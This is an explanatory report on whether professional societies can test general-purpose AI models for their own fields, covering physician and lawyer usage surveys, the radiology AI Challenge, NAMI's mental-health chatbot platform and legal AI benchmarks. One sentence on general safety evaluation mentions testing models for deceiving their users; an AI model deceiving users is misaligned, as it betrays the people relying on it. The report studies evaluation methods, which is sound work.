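# Can Professional Societies Evaluate General-Purpose AI Models for Their Own Fields?

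## What professional societies do and what they would be testing

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can handle tasks in many fields. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and accountants now use them at work, although nobody built them for any one of those professions. A professional society is a body that a profession runs for itself, or that exists to serve or govern one profession, such as a medical college, a bar association or an engineering institute. Some of these societies already write examinations, publish technical standards or inspect laboratories, which makes them plausible candidates for domain evaluation, or testing how well and how safely AI does the work of one profession. Whether they can do this, and then vouch for what they have tested, depends on the powers they hold and on what exactly they test.

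Adam Rodman, an internal medicine physician and Harvard Medical School professor, uses ChatGPT when a case stumps him. He told Business Insider (*This is your doctor on ChatGPT*) that he is open about this with patients, and he avoids typing in private medical information. Any doctor can put a clinical question to a model that no medical body has tested, which leaves the doctor's own judgement to catch a wrong answer before it affects the patient. Rodman also worked on an interview study of generalist physicians who had tried ChatGPT-4 on three mock cases. Its title, *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, refers to the same safeguard (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026).

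The safeguard weakens when doctors ask about things they know less well, and they do ask such questions. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how 950,000 American clinicians used OpenEvidence, an AI product made for medicine. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), 51.9% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about treatments outside their own specialty. The study is evidence about clinicians' habits, not about general-purpose models, but there is no obvious reason why clinicians would not ask ChatGPT the same kinds of questions.

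### How many professionals use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), a membership body for American physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026. Its announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reported that 81% use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The detailed results, in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), show that the 81% covers any awareness or use of AI among the 1,342 physicians who answered that question. It includes 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The share who had brought at least one use into their practice was 72%, which is the better figure to compare with the 38%. The question listed kinds of use, not kinds of tool, so the results don't separate general-purpose models from dedicated medical software. The most common use was summaries of research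 and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% reported help with diagnosis.

British figures come closer to separating the two. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* describes the college's 2025 survey, in which 2,108 British family doctors (GPs) answered questions on AI written by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. In an article with the same title, Clinical Services Journal reported that 13% used tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves, such as ChatGPT, and 4% used both. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 28% of the 597 GPs who said what they used AI for named clinical decision-making. That is about 8% of everyone who answered. Some British GPs therefore shared Rodman's habit in 2025, but it was not yet typical.

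More lawyers use general-purpose AI tools than tools made for their profession. In *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), the State Bar of Texas reported that 62% of attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% (roughly four in ten of all attorneys surveyed) use ChatGPT, while 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers. Commercial surveys found higher rates. 8am (2026), a legal technology company, found that 69% of some 1,300 legal professionals used general-purpose tools at work. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on a sample of just over 700.

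*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) tracks American workers' use of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It uses a single survey, so its figures for different professions can be compared. In early 2026, 63% of people in architecture and engineering occupations used generative AI for their jobs, up from 30% in mid-2024. In legal occupations, the share rose from 17% to 65% over the same period, then fell to 53% in the next quarter. The drop may well be noise, because each wave of the survey has only about 5,000 respondents (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*), and few of them are lawyers. Across all American workers, the share was 45% in May 2026.

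The AMA also asked physicians what would help them adopt an AI tool. Validation of its safety and efficacy by a trusted entity, with monitoring over time, was important to 88%. A recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty was important to 48%. A medical society's endorsement without test results would therefore be less persuasive than validation.

### The bodies and their powers

So far this report has cited the AMA, the State Bar of Texas and the GPs' college for surveys that counted users but did not test any tools. What else a society could do depends on its type. The table lists six types, with an example from each of three professions.

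| Type of body | Medicine | Law | Engineering | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership association | American Medical Association | American Bar Association | National Society of Professional Engineers | Its own members, who can resign |
| Learned society | Royal Society of Medicine | American Law Institute | Royal Academy of Engineering | Nobody |
| Examination board | National Board of Medical Examiners | National Conference of Bar Examiners | NCEES | Nobody directly; regulators demand a pass |
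| Licensing regulator | Texas Medical Board | Supreme Court of Texas | Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Everyone who practises in its territory |
| Standards developer | Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute | American Bar Association (model conduct rules) | American Society of Mechanical Engineers | Nobody, until a law, regulator or contract adopts the standard |
| Accreditor | College of American Pathologists (laboratories) | American Bar Association's accrediting council (law schools) | ABET (engineering degrees) | Organisations that want its recognition |

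Only the licensing regulator has legal power of its own. A Texas engineer who breaks the board's rules can lose the right to practise, while a voluntary association can at most expel a member. The other bodies rely on outside institutions for their power. A boiler code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers is advisory until a state writes it into law. An accreditor has leverage when something valuable, such as public funding or a graduate's right to sit the licensing examination, depends on its approval.

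Some professional bodies fit more than one row of the table. The American Bar Association appears in three. The State Bar of Texas surveys its members as any association might, but every lawyer licensed in Texas has to belong to it. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) both represents and regulates surveyors. Its professional standard on the responsible use of AI took effect in March 2026, according to RICS's *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (2026). This kind of standard applies to surveyors who use AI tools, not to the companies that make them.

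The same limit applies to all six types of body in the table, none of which can order an AI developer to submit a model for testing. Government product regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, have powers over makers, but only for products within their remit. In newsGP's *Study finds 20% of UK GPs now using AI in practice*, Rob Hosking, who chairs the technology committee of the Australian GPs' college, said that doctors should not use generative AI for clinical decision support until someone has validated it with the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's regulator of medical products. He did not suggest that the college could do the validating.

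### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test

Software that looks for fractures in X-rays has one job. Its input is always an X-ray, and its output is always a judgement on whether a bone is broken. Suppose the testers have 1,000 X-rays that the developer never saw, and specialists have established that 200 of them show a fracture. If the software flags 184 of those 200, its sensitivity (the share of fractures it catches) is 92%. If it clears 760 of the other 800, its specificity (the share of X-rays without a fracture that it clears) is 95%. A second team testing the same software on the same X-rays should get the same two numbers.

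In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) identify three requirements that such a test meets. It is targeted because it measures performance against the software's defined objective. It is well scoped because the test images can cover the uses for which people will rely on the software. It is reproducible because independent evaluators get consistent results. They argue that lawmakers came to expect all three from AI audits because the AI lawmakers had in mind was single-task software like this.

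A general-purpose model has no fixed input, output or intended use. Its basic training consists of predicting missing or following text, but people use it for other purposes, which they choose with each question. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) describes a poll of physicians who already used general-purpose models. More than 60% had used them to check drug interactions, and more than half had sought support with a diagnosis. The same models can also draft letters to insurers. Because there is no single objective to measure, evaluators test general abilities such as reasoning instead. They do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Wang and colleagues consider the link between such scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

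They also object to any testing of a model apart from its use. Harm arises from the combination of a model with particular users, institutions and aims, so a test of the model alone cannot reveal it. They would have regulators focus on applications and consequences instead. The concerns in legal drafting are invented content and client confidentiality, while in programming they are security holes.

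Wang and colleagues write for lawmakers, but much of their argument favours professional societies, because societies are good at knowing what can go wrong in a particular kind of work. A society can also restore some of what was lost with general-purpose models by specifying the task. "Does this model find every interaction that a pharmacist would flag in these 500 prescriptions?" has a clear target and boundary, unlike "Is this model good at medicine?" However, the result holds only for that task, and doctors can still ask the model anything. Reproducibility is harder to restore. Wang and colleagues point out that even on a well-specified task, results change with the wording of the instructions and with any extra training, so two careful teams can test nominally the same model and get different results.

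### Model, product and deployment

Part of that disagreement goes away once the testers specify whether they tested a model, a product or a deployment. A model is the trained system on its own, which testers can question directly. A product is the model plus the instructions, search tools, filters and interface through which people use it. A deployment is a product in use at a particular workplace, with that workplace's data, staff and procedures.

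ChatGPT for Clinicians shows how a product can perform differently from the model it is built on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes the clinical search, citations and pre-built skills that the company added to the underlying model. OpenAI then compared the product with the model alone on HealthBench Professional, its own benchmark of chat tasks for clinicians. Neowin's *OpenAI launches 'ChatGPT for Clinicians' to streamline medical workflows* reports that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 59.0 inside the product, higher than it scored alone. OpenAI made the model, the product and the benchmark, so the result is not independent. But the direction of the difference is enough to show that a society that tested only the bare model would have published a score for something its members were not using.

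Deployment adds differences that no developer can measure in advance. One hospital may connect the product to patient records and have a pharmacist check its suggestions, while at another a tired junior doctor may paste in an incomplete patient history. Physicians already judge tools partly by their setting. In the AMA survey, 71% were concerned about patient privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools the institution supplied. British GPs who found their own tools may simply be using them in a browser, with no local procedure to test.

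A society with a limited budget has to trade breadth against detail when it decides what to test. Results for a model are relevant to every product built on it, but only loosely. Results for one hospital's deployment are very useful to that hospital but much less useful to others. Results for a product fall between the two in both breadth and detail, and products are what members choose.

The society must also decide what to do with the results. Evaluation is the testing itself, and it produces a finding. OpenAI's comparison on HealthBench Professional was an evaluation, and it did not oblige anyone to act. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets stated requirements. In the United States, authorised private bodies certify electronic health record software against published federal criteria. Certifying AI is harder because the product may change a week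 later. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation, such as a clinic, laboratory or school, is competent to do certain work. The College of American Pathologists, a society of physicians, accredits laboratories. A medical society might similarly accredit a hospital's arrangements for choosing and supervising AI without judging any model.

General safety evaluation, or horizontal evaluation, is easy to confuse with domain evaluation. It tests a model for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour that matter across all fields, such as helping to make biological weapons or deceiving its users. AI developers, government institutes and specialist evaluators do this work, but a model could pass all their tests and still get a child's dose of paracetamol wrong.

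## What medical bodies have tested so far

Radiology offers the clearest example of a medical society helping to test AI models. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, launched a testing platform called the Healthcare AI Challenge in November 2024, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Healthcare AI Challenge to Crowdsource Input from Clinicians* (2024). Its academic partners were Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and the radiology departments of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Washington. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a society with 42,000 members, was also a founder. Mass General Brigham's AI business hosts the platform, and the ACR joined so that its members could use it, according to Mass General Brigham's *Collaborative of Prominent Academic Institutions Launches Groundbreaking Healthcare AI Challenge*.

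The Challenge is for foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. These include general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini, as well as some radiology-only models, which can draft a report, list the main findings or answer questions about a scan.

### How radiologists grade a model

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham pits AI models against each other in arena-style challenge*, Keith Dreyer, the hospital group's chief data science officer, explained the project by saying that the Food and Drug Administration had approved nearly 1,000 algorithms for narrow clinical tasks but had not cleared a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Hospitals that wanted to use one had no regulatory decision to rely on.

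In Fornell's *ACR partners to create AI foundational model assessment website*, Christoph Wald, vice chair of the ACR's board, described the simplest version of the test. The organisers collect chest X-rays and the radiologists' original reports, then run several models on the same X-rays. Radiologists log in and score the reports without knowing whether a model or a colleague wrote each one, and they can add comments.

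Other tasks on the platform include listing an image's key findings and proposing a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them. Raters place each answer on a scale of clinical skill from medical student to attending physician, a fully qualified doctor who takes responsibility for patients. Their ratings determine how models rank on a leaderboard, and the best models are then compared directly with human clinicians. Anyone can follow the results, but only verified health professionals can contribute to the ranking.

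The test of fracture software had an answer key, but in this one a report counts as good if other radiologists looking at the same image would accept it. That suits free text, since two sound reports on one X-ray can differ in wording, order and emphasis. Doctors can also understand the result at once, because most radiologists know what to expect from a first-year trainee's report.

A radiologist rating a report can overlook the same faint nodule that the model overlooked, and then both the report and the rating are wrong. Only later evidence, such as a CT scan or a biopsy, would expose the mistake. Wald told Fornell that when nobody can explain how a model works, "at the very least we can say they do work". But ratings alone show only that the reports satisfied radiologists who saw the images.

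### The 2025 exercise

In May 2025 the organisers ran the test at the ACR's annual meeting, where 113 board-certified radiologists made 2,840 blinded evaluations of 117 chest X-ray reports. They found 65.4% of the AI reports acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the reports by radiologists. These figures come from *Harrison.ai's Foundation Model Achieves Breakthrough Results in Independent US Healthcare AI Challenge*, a press release from the Sydney company whose model generated the AI reports. The company called the results preliminary, and neither Mass General Brigham nor the ACR seems to have published a full account.

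The comparison with human reports is the most useful part of the design because it helps readers interpret the 65.4% figure. The radiologists rejected about a third of the AI reports, but they also rejected about a fifth of their colleagues' reports, so some rejections must reflect ordinary differences of opinion or strict marking rather than dangerous errors. The AI reports still did clearly worse, with a rejection rate about 1.7 times as high. Harrison.ai also stated that participants couldn't reliably tell the AI and human reports apart, but didn't say how often they guessed correctly.

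On average, each radiologist made about 25 evaluations and each report received about 24. That many ratings measure precisely how radiologists judged those 117 reports. They are weaker evidence of how the model would do on other X-rays, because rating the same report many times adds no new X-rays to the test. The release also omits what was wrong with the rejected reports. A report could have been judged unacceptable because it missed a collapsed lung or because it contained a clumsy sentence.

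Harrison.ai trained the model, Harrison.rad.1, on millions of medical images and radiology reports, and it is not a general-purpose model. On its page *Harrison.rad.1 is Open*, the company offers the model for research only, not patient care, and now promotes a successor, Harrison.Rad 1.5. The one widely circulated Challenge result is therefore for a model that ACR members could not use to report on their patients' X-rays, and it is not direct evidence about the chatbots they could use for that purpose.

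It would be risky to guess how a general-purpose model would have scored in the Challenge. Harrison.ai says that in its own comparison, outside the Challenge, Harrison.rad.1 beat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on VQA-Rad, a public set of questions about medical images. But Darwin Research describes a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed specialised clinical AI tools on three medical benchmarks. Those benchmarks used written questions, so the results don't establish which kind of model would do better on X-rays.

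Results also vary widely between models, even on the same task. In a debate covered by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dr Hong said that the acceptability of AI chest X-ray reports had ranged from 28% to 67%, and the share with hallucinations (content that the model made up) from 5% to 55%. A society that tested one model and let members assume that others were similar could badly mislead them.

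Acceptance rates also depend on who rates the reports. ReachMD summarises a study in which thoracic radiologists accepted 88.4% of AI-generated chest X-ray reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports. The human reports scored almost ten points higher than those at the ACR meeting, so the AI scores of 65.4% and 88.4% can't be compared directly. It is fairer to compare the gap between human and AI reports within each exercise, which was 14.2 percentage points at the ACR meeting and 0.8 in the other study. Despite the smaller gap, most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace human ones.

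For general-purpose models, the 2025 exercise is mainly evidence about the method. The ACR and its partners got more than a hundred specialists to grade AI output blind, at a meeting that many of them would have attended anyway. The procedure doesn't depend on who made the model, so the organisers could run GPT or Gemini on the same X-rays and have the same kind of panel grade the reports.

### What has happened since

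The founders had planned to move quickly. Dreyer expected three or four more competitions by early 2025, according to *Health Systems Launch Challenge To Compare, Rank AI Models* (2024), a news item from the pathology society ASCP. The launch statement also promised to hold events in pathology and genomics and to add publicly available text-based models. These would presumably include the general-purpose models that doctors already use.

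The ACR was still promoting the Challenge in 2026. *Guiding imaging AI from innovation to impact* (Wald, 2026) described it as a secure place for radiologists to grade foundation models on real radiology tasks. The ACR reported that Wald also presented it at that year's European Congress of Radiology. Neither account included a score for any model. Two years after the launch, there seems to be no published Challenge result for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The organisers may have unreleased results, but a radiologist choosing a tool today cannot use them.

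The American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote in a 2026 column that more and more practices were using radiology-specific foundation models to draft reports, under the supervision of research ethics boards. It said that proofreading the drafts was, at best, like working with a senior trainee. The ACR is working on ways to monitor such models through Assess-AI, its registry of how AI products perform in use.

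### A patient organisation tests chatbots

The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI) has a project that focuses on the chatbots the public uses. NAMI is an American advocacy organisation for people with mental illness and their families, not a professional society, and it doesn't represent psychiatrists or set standards for them. Its project is still relevant because a professional society that wanted to test general-purpose models would face most of the same choices.

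The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2025) announced in December that it would evaluate AI chatbots with John Torous and the Division of Digital Psychiatry he directs at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard-affiliated hospital. The first phases cover whether chatbots respond safely to someone in distress, give accurate information, and treat people from different cultures with respect. In a poll for NAMI, 12% of American adults said they were likely to use an AI chatbot for mental health treatment or therapy in the next six months.

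The technical basis is a platform called MindBench.ai, which *MindBenchAI* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Torous and three people from NAMI co-wrote the paper. The platform profiles each AI system and tests its performance. A profile records facts that matter to a user regardless of how capable the model is, such as how long a company keeps conversations and whether it has a privacy policy. Reviewers answer each question with a yes, a no or a number, and link the answer to its source. They keep separate profiles for models and products.

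The second part of the profile describes a model's conversational style, since a chatbot that agrees with everything may reinforce a user's delusions. The team assesses style by giving models personality tests designed for people, including the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. These tests are the least convincing part of the platform, because many psychologists doubt that Myers-Briggs types are reliable even for humans, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it behaves with someone in crisis.

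The performance tests are closer to clinical work. One, the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, is a questionnaire that predates chatbots and measures whether people can recognise a helpful reply to someone at risk. In one item, a client says that their thoughts are too terrible to tell anybody. One helper answers that, as a professional, they know how to be objective. The other acknowledges the client's fear that people would be shocked. Experts rated the first reply −2.14 on average and the second +2.14, on a scale from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate).

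The model has to rate the same two replies. If it gives them +1 and +2, it misses the experts' average by 3.14 points on the first reply and 0.14 on the second. The platform reports the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Here that is about 2.2, while a model that matched the experts exactly would score 0. Squaring makes one bad misjudgement count for more than several small ones, which seems right for suicide prevention. The platform also keeps the spread of the experts' ratings, and on this item they disagreed much more about the first reply than about the second.

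However, this test measures whether a model can judge other people's replies. A model might recognise a poor answer on a questionnaire and still write one late in a long, distressing conversation. To address part of this problem, NAMI says the team will write realistic scenarios, collect the chatbots' answers, and ask clinicians and people with experience of mental illness to review them. Dwyer and colleagues also acknowledge that single exchanges can't show how months of use affect a person's wellbeing.

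Several groups help set the criteria. For the technical profile, three raters reviewed the 105 questions that Torous's group had used to assess mental health apps. They kept 48 and added 59 new ones, then sought comments from app users, a patient advisory board and the Society of Digital Psychiatry. Torous's group had developed its app framework with the American Psychiatric Association, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and NAMI's *MindBench.ai*, so a professional society had some indirect influence. Psychiatry trainees at the hospital wrote 75 further clinical cases. For the joint benchmarks, NAMI's *FAQ* lists its own staff and volunteers, family members and peers alongside Torous's division.

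So far the partners have published more about their method than about the chatbots. When the peer-reviewed journal version of the platform paper, *Mindbench.ai*, appeared in November 2025, the platform was in beta testing and the team was still validating the new cases on medication and on mental health around childbirth. NAMI has said that findings will follow in phases, but none from the joint project seem to be public yet. It has also ruled out a seal of approval and says it will never endorse a particular AI product. Users will be able to compare tools on measures such as the accuracy of their crisis-line information, but will have to decide for themselves whether a tool is good enough.

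### Competitions for single-task algorithms

Medical societies have more experience testing software built for specific tasks. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) runs regular AI competitions on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. RSNA's *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard* explains that radiology departments around the world contribute scans with the patients' identities removed, and anyone can enter an algorithm. More than 1,500 teams took part in the 2023 contest to find breast cancer on mammograms. The results were published in *Radiology*, and RSNA says a combination of the leading algorithms approached human-level accuracy.

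China held a similar contest in 2026, but the state ran it. The national health insurance authority and the Guangxi regional government attracted 1,332 teams and set problems from real patient data in eight areas, including lungs, kidneys and breasts. The president-elect of the Chinese Medical Association's radiology society was a judge, according to Xinhua's *新华智见丨让算法从赛场走向诊室* (2026). Some of the tasks were unrelated to diagnosis. One team's entry also flagged spliced or duplicate images for insurance staff to check.

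These contests show that societies can gather test data on a large scale, keep to a fixed scoring method and publish their findings. Those skills would be useful for testing general-purpose models. But every entry was single-task software, so a doctor can't learn anything about ChatGPT from the results.

### Societies' material in other people's tests

Societies have often contributed to tests of general-purpose AI without running them. Researchers led by the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on cases from 21 specialties. They used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care, and they presented each case in 16 versions that varied details such as race and gender. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, published by Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that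 the product's crisis alerts were inconsistent when users described specific plans to harm themselves.

Agreed guidelines help with this kind of work because individual clinicians often disagree. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 50 clinicians to judge the urgency of psychiatric cases, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. A society can decide which answer the profession will defend, even though it can't remove that disagreement.

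Companies also base tests on societies' guidelines. Sword Health, a digital health company, used guidelines from the American Psychological Association to build its MindEval benchmark and tested 12 models with it, according to Pennic's *Sword Health Launches MindEval* (2025). Radiology Business' *Are LLMs ready for radiology?* describes a study in which radiologists asked five public chatbots 40 questions about lung cancer. They based the questions on Lung-RADS, a system for reporting lung scans, and on guidelines from the Fleischner Society, which specialises in chest imaging. The best chatbot, a version of GPT, answered just over 75% accurately. The use of a society's guidelines does not mean that the society approved the test in any of these cases.

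Professional examinations are another ready source of test questions. Young, Paloka and colleagues gave GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models questions from the ACR's examination for trainee radiologists in *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*. Outsiders have therefore already compared the main general-purpose models on material the ACR owns, which provides a limited form of the comparison missing from the Challenge.

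An older British study shows why a pass or a fail shouldn't be given too much weight. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* (2022) tested a narrow X-ray tool on ten mock versions of one part of the examination that British radiologists take. Each version had 30 X-rays and a pass mark of 90%. The tool passed two of the ten. The average radiologist in the study passed only four, although all 26 had passed the real examination within the previous year. With so few X-rays and such a high pass mark, two or three hard images could decide the result.

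### Guidance without testing

Some of the best-known medical bodies have published guidance on AI. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, issued an ethics paper in 2026. In October 2026, the AMA followed with a framework for agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps with little human direction. Alongside the Challenge, the ACR has drafted its first practice parameter for AI in imaging, which gives guidance on how radiologists should work with such tools.

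Guidance and testing provide different information. A radiologist may learn from an ethics paper that checking an AI draft is a professional duty. The exercise at the ACR meeting shows that colleagues rejected about one draft in three from one particular model, which the radiologist can use to judge whether checking and correcting the drafts would take longer than writing the reports from scratch. Guidance lasts longer, however, because a duty to check also applies to next year's models, while the 65.4% figure applies to a model that its maker has already replaced.

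Societies outside radiology and mental health, such as those for heart disease, cancer or eye care, may have run tests that attracted less attention. Among the bodies in the table, only a patient organisation and groups of outside researchers focus on general-purpose models or products.

| Body | Object tested | Method | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR, with Mass General Brigham and academic partners | Harrison.rad.1, a radiology-specific model | 113 radiologists rated 117 chest X-ray reports blind | 65.4% of AI reports acceptable, against 79.6% of radiologists' reports |
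| RSNA | Algorithms that read mammograms | Open competition with more than 1,500 teams | Leading algorithms in combination approached human-level accuracy |
| NAMI (a patient organisation), with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center | General-purpose models and mental health products | Profiles, expert-rated replies and review of chatbots' answers | A paper on the platform; apparently no joint findings yet |
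| Mount Sinai researchers, using 56 societies' guidelines | ChatGPT Health, a product | Cases from 21 specialties, each in 16 versions | Inconsistent suicide-crisis alerts |
| Young and colleagues, using the ACR's examination | GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models | Questions for trainee radiologists | A comparison of the models' accuracy |
| American College of Physicians | None | Ethics paper (2026) | Guidance only |
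| AMA | None | Framework for agentic AI (October 2026) | Guidance only |

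## What legal, engineering and financial bodies have tested so far

Like the AMA and the American College of Physicians, bar associations have mostly written guidance on AI. A testing company, an Australian law firm and a few groups of law librarians have done most of the evaluations in law.

### Duties and checklists for lawyers

The American Bar Association issued its first ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), lawyers don't have to become experts, but they must reasonably understand what the specific tool they use can and cannot do. Knowing that chatbots invent cases is therefore not enough. Lawyers who use ChatGPT for research also need some idea of how often it makes mistakes, and they have to find that out themselves.

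The State Bar of Arizona's 2026 *GenAI Tool Evaluation Checklist for Legal Practice* lists steps for meeting the duty. It says lawyers should ask the vendor in writing for accuracy figures, error rates or benchmark results for the intended work. They should also look up every citation themselves and keep checking output quality, because model updates can change it. A large firm negotiating a contract may get answers, but a sole practitioner with a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription probably won't. The State Bar accepts that major vendors may not negotiate individual terms.

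Both bodies have added to the demand for test results but have supplied none. That demand is growing as lawyers rely more on language models, according to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026).

### A bar that scored ChatGPT

The State Bar of Nevada's *AI Resources for Solo Small Firms* rates five products out of 50. Three or four Nevada lawyers scored each product independently, and the bar averaged their scores. ChatGPT got 31.7 and Claude Pro got 31.62. Among the products made for lawyers, the document review tool Luminance got 32.5; the research tool Vincent AI got 36.5; and Clearbrief, which checks the facts and citations in legal briefs, got 40.5.

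McMullan, Wiseman and Switlyk, in *AI Product Review for Solo Practitioners and Small Firms*, describe how ChatGPT performed in their own areas of practice. They liked it for brainstorming, summaries and first drafts of generic letters. In legal research, its answers usually mixed sound references with completely wrong ones, and on complex questions, checking the answers often took longer than doing the research without AI. They gave it 3.2 out of 5 for accuracy and reliability.

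Aldous, Hooge and colleagues (2024) scored AI tools on ten criteria, each worth five points, so accuracy counted for no more than market reputation. Vincent AI beat ChatGPT by 4.8 points overall, but only 0.55 of that came from accuracy, where Vincent AI scored 3.75. Most of the rest came from privacy, support and innovation. A lawyer might reasonably choose Vincent AI for its privacy protections, but the totals don't show that its answers were much better.

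The ChatGPT review also doesn't include its questions or a count of errors, so nobody can repeat it with a newer model or convert 3.2 into an error rate. The lawyers used GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI has since replaced. In a companion review, Rothenberg, Shomshor and Willick (2024) assessed Claude Pro when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and couldn't search the web.

The Nevada bar's AI task force also recommended a product, Clearbrief, "with minor reservations" (McMullan, Rapoport and Askeroth, 2025, *Clearbrief Review*). That is closer to an endorsement than anything NAMI is prepared to give mental health chatbots, and it was based on a handful of lawyers trying out the software.

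### Law librarians and a British working group

Law librarians help lawyers choose research tools, and some have run small comparisons of them. In February 2025, three librarians from large law firms presented one to the Southern California Association of Law Libraries. LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reported that they put three questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI and compared the answers on six factors, including accuracy, depth and the sources cited.

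All three products gave the correct deadline when asked about federal appeals. Their answers differed on whether employees can sue under a recent California law on leave after reproductive loss. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw found no such right, while Vincent AI found one and cited a regulation that the other two missed. Mark Gediman, one of the librarians, declined to say which answer was right.

The last question was which standard California courts apply in appeals about class actions. Every product named the correct standard, but Lexis+ AI left out a rule that requires some of these appeals immediately. A lawyer who relied on that answer could lose the right to appeal. The librarians caught this omission, which a right-or-wrong mark would have hidden. Three questions are far too few to rank the products, and the librarians didn't test ChatGPT or any other general-purpose product.

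Some librarians want a more systematic approach. LLRX's *Evaluating Generative AI for Legal Research* describes a 2024 plan for a shared list of research tasks, with questions and rubrics (written lists of what a good answer must contain) that any librarian could use. The plan was meant to replace one-off trials, which take time and produce inconsistent results. The article reports no results of its own. A panel at the American Association of Law Libraries' 2025 conference also discussed benchmarks and rubrics, according to LawNext's *At Law Librarians Annual Meeting, Panel Tackles the Challenge of Benchmarking AI* (2025).

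In Britain, the legal technology group Litig brought together law firms, suppliers, regulators and universities to create a common AI benchmark. They found it hard to agree on what to measure and instead published a transparency charter and a standard form for suppliers to describe a product's underlying models, intended use, performance, limitations and testing. The form would make suppliers' claims easier to compare, but someone else would still have to check them.

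### AI products against working lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran the first large comparison of legal AI products with lawyers and published the results in February 2025. Eight law firms helped build a set of more than 500 sample tasks with ideal answers. A legal services company recruited lawyers to do the same work, which they received as an ordinary client assignment. They had two weeks and didn't know they were part of a study.

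Vals AI used a model judge, an AI model that scores another system's answers. The judge checked whether each response contained each element of the ideal answer. Vals AI estimated that marking everything by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
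| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Redlining (proposing or explaining contract changes) | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Research in EDGAR, a database of company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

Vals AI's commentary gives Harvey Assistant 59.4% for redlining, but the lawyers outscored it by a wide margin on either figure. AI's four-point lead in data extraction could easily be due to chance, though its larger leads are less likely to be. LawNext reported that the products were also six to 80 times faster than the lawyers.

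Some of the lawyers' low scores came from short answers. Asked whether one party could end a contract for breach, the lawyers correctly answered yes but lost marks for not mentioning that the other party sometimes had a period to fix the breach. A client about to end the contract would need to know that. For other questions, a busy client might prefer the shorter answer, so a low score doesn't always mean poor legal work.

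All four products in the February results were made for lawyers. Vals AI says the most common request it then received was to include general-purpose products. Its October 2025 *VLAIR* study of legal research added ChatGPT. Legal research was the most common use of AI among attorneys in the State Bar of Texas survey, at 53%.

Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

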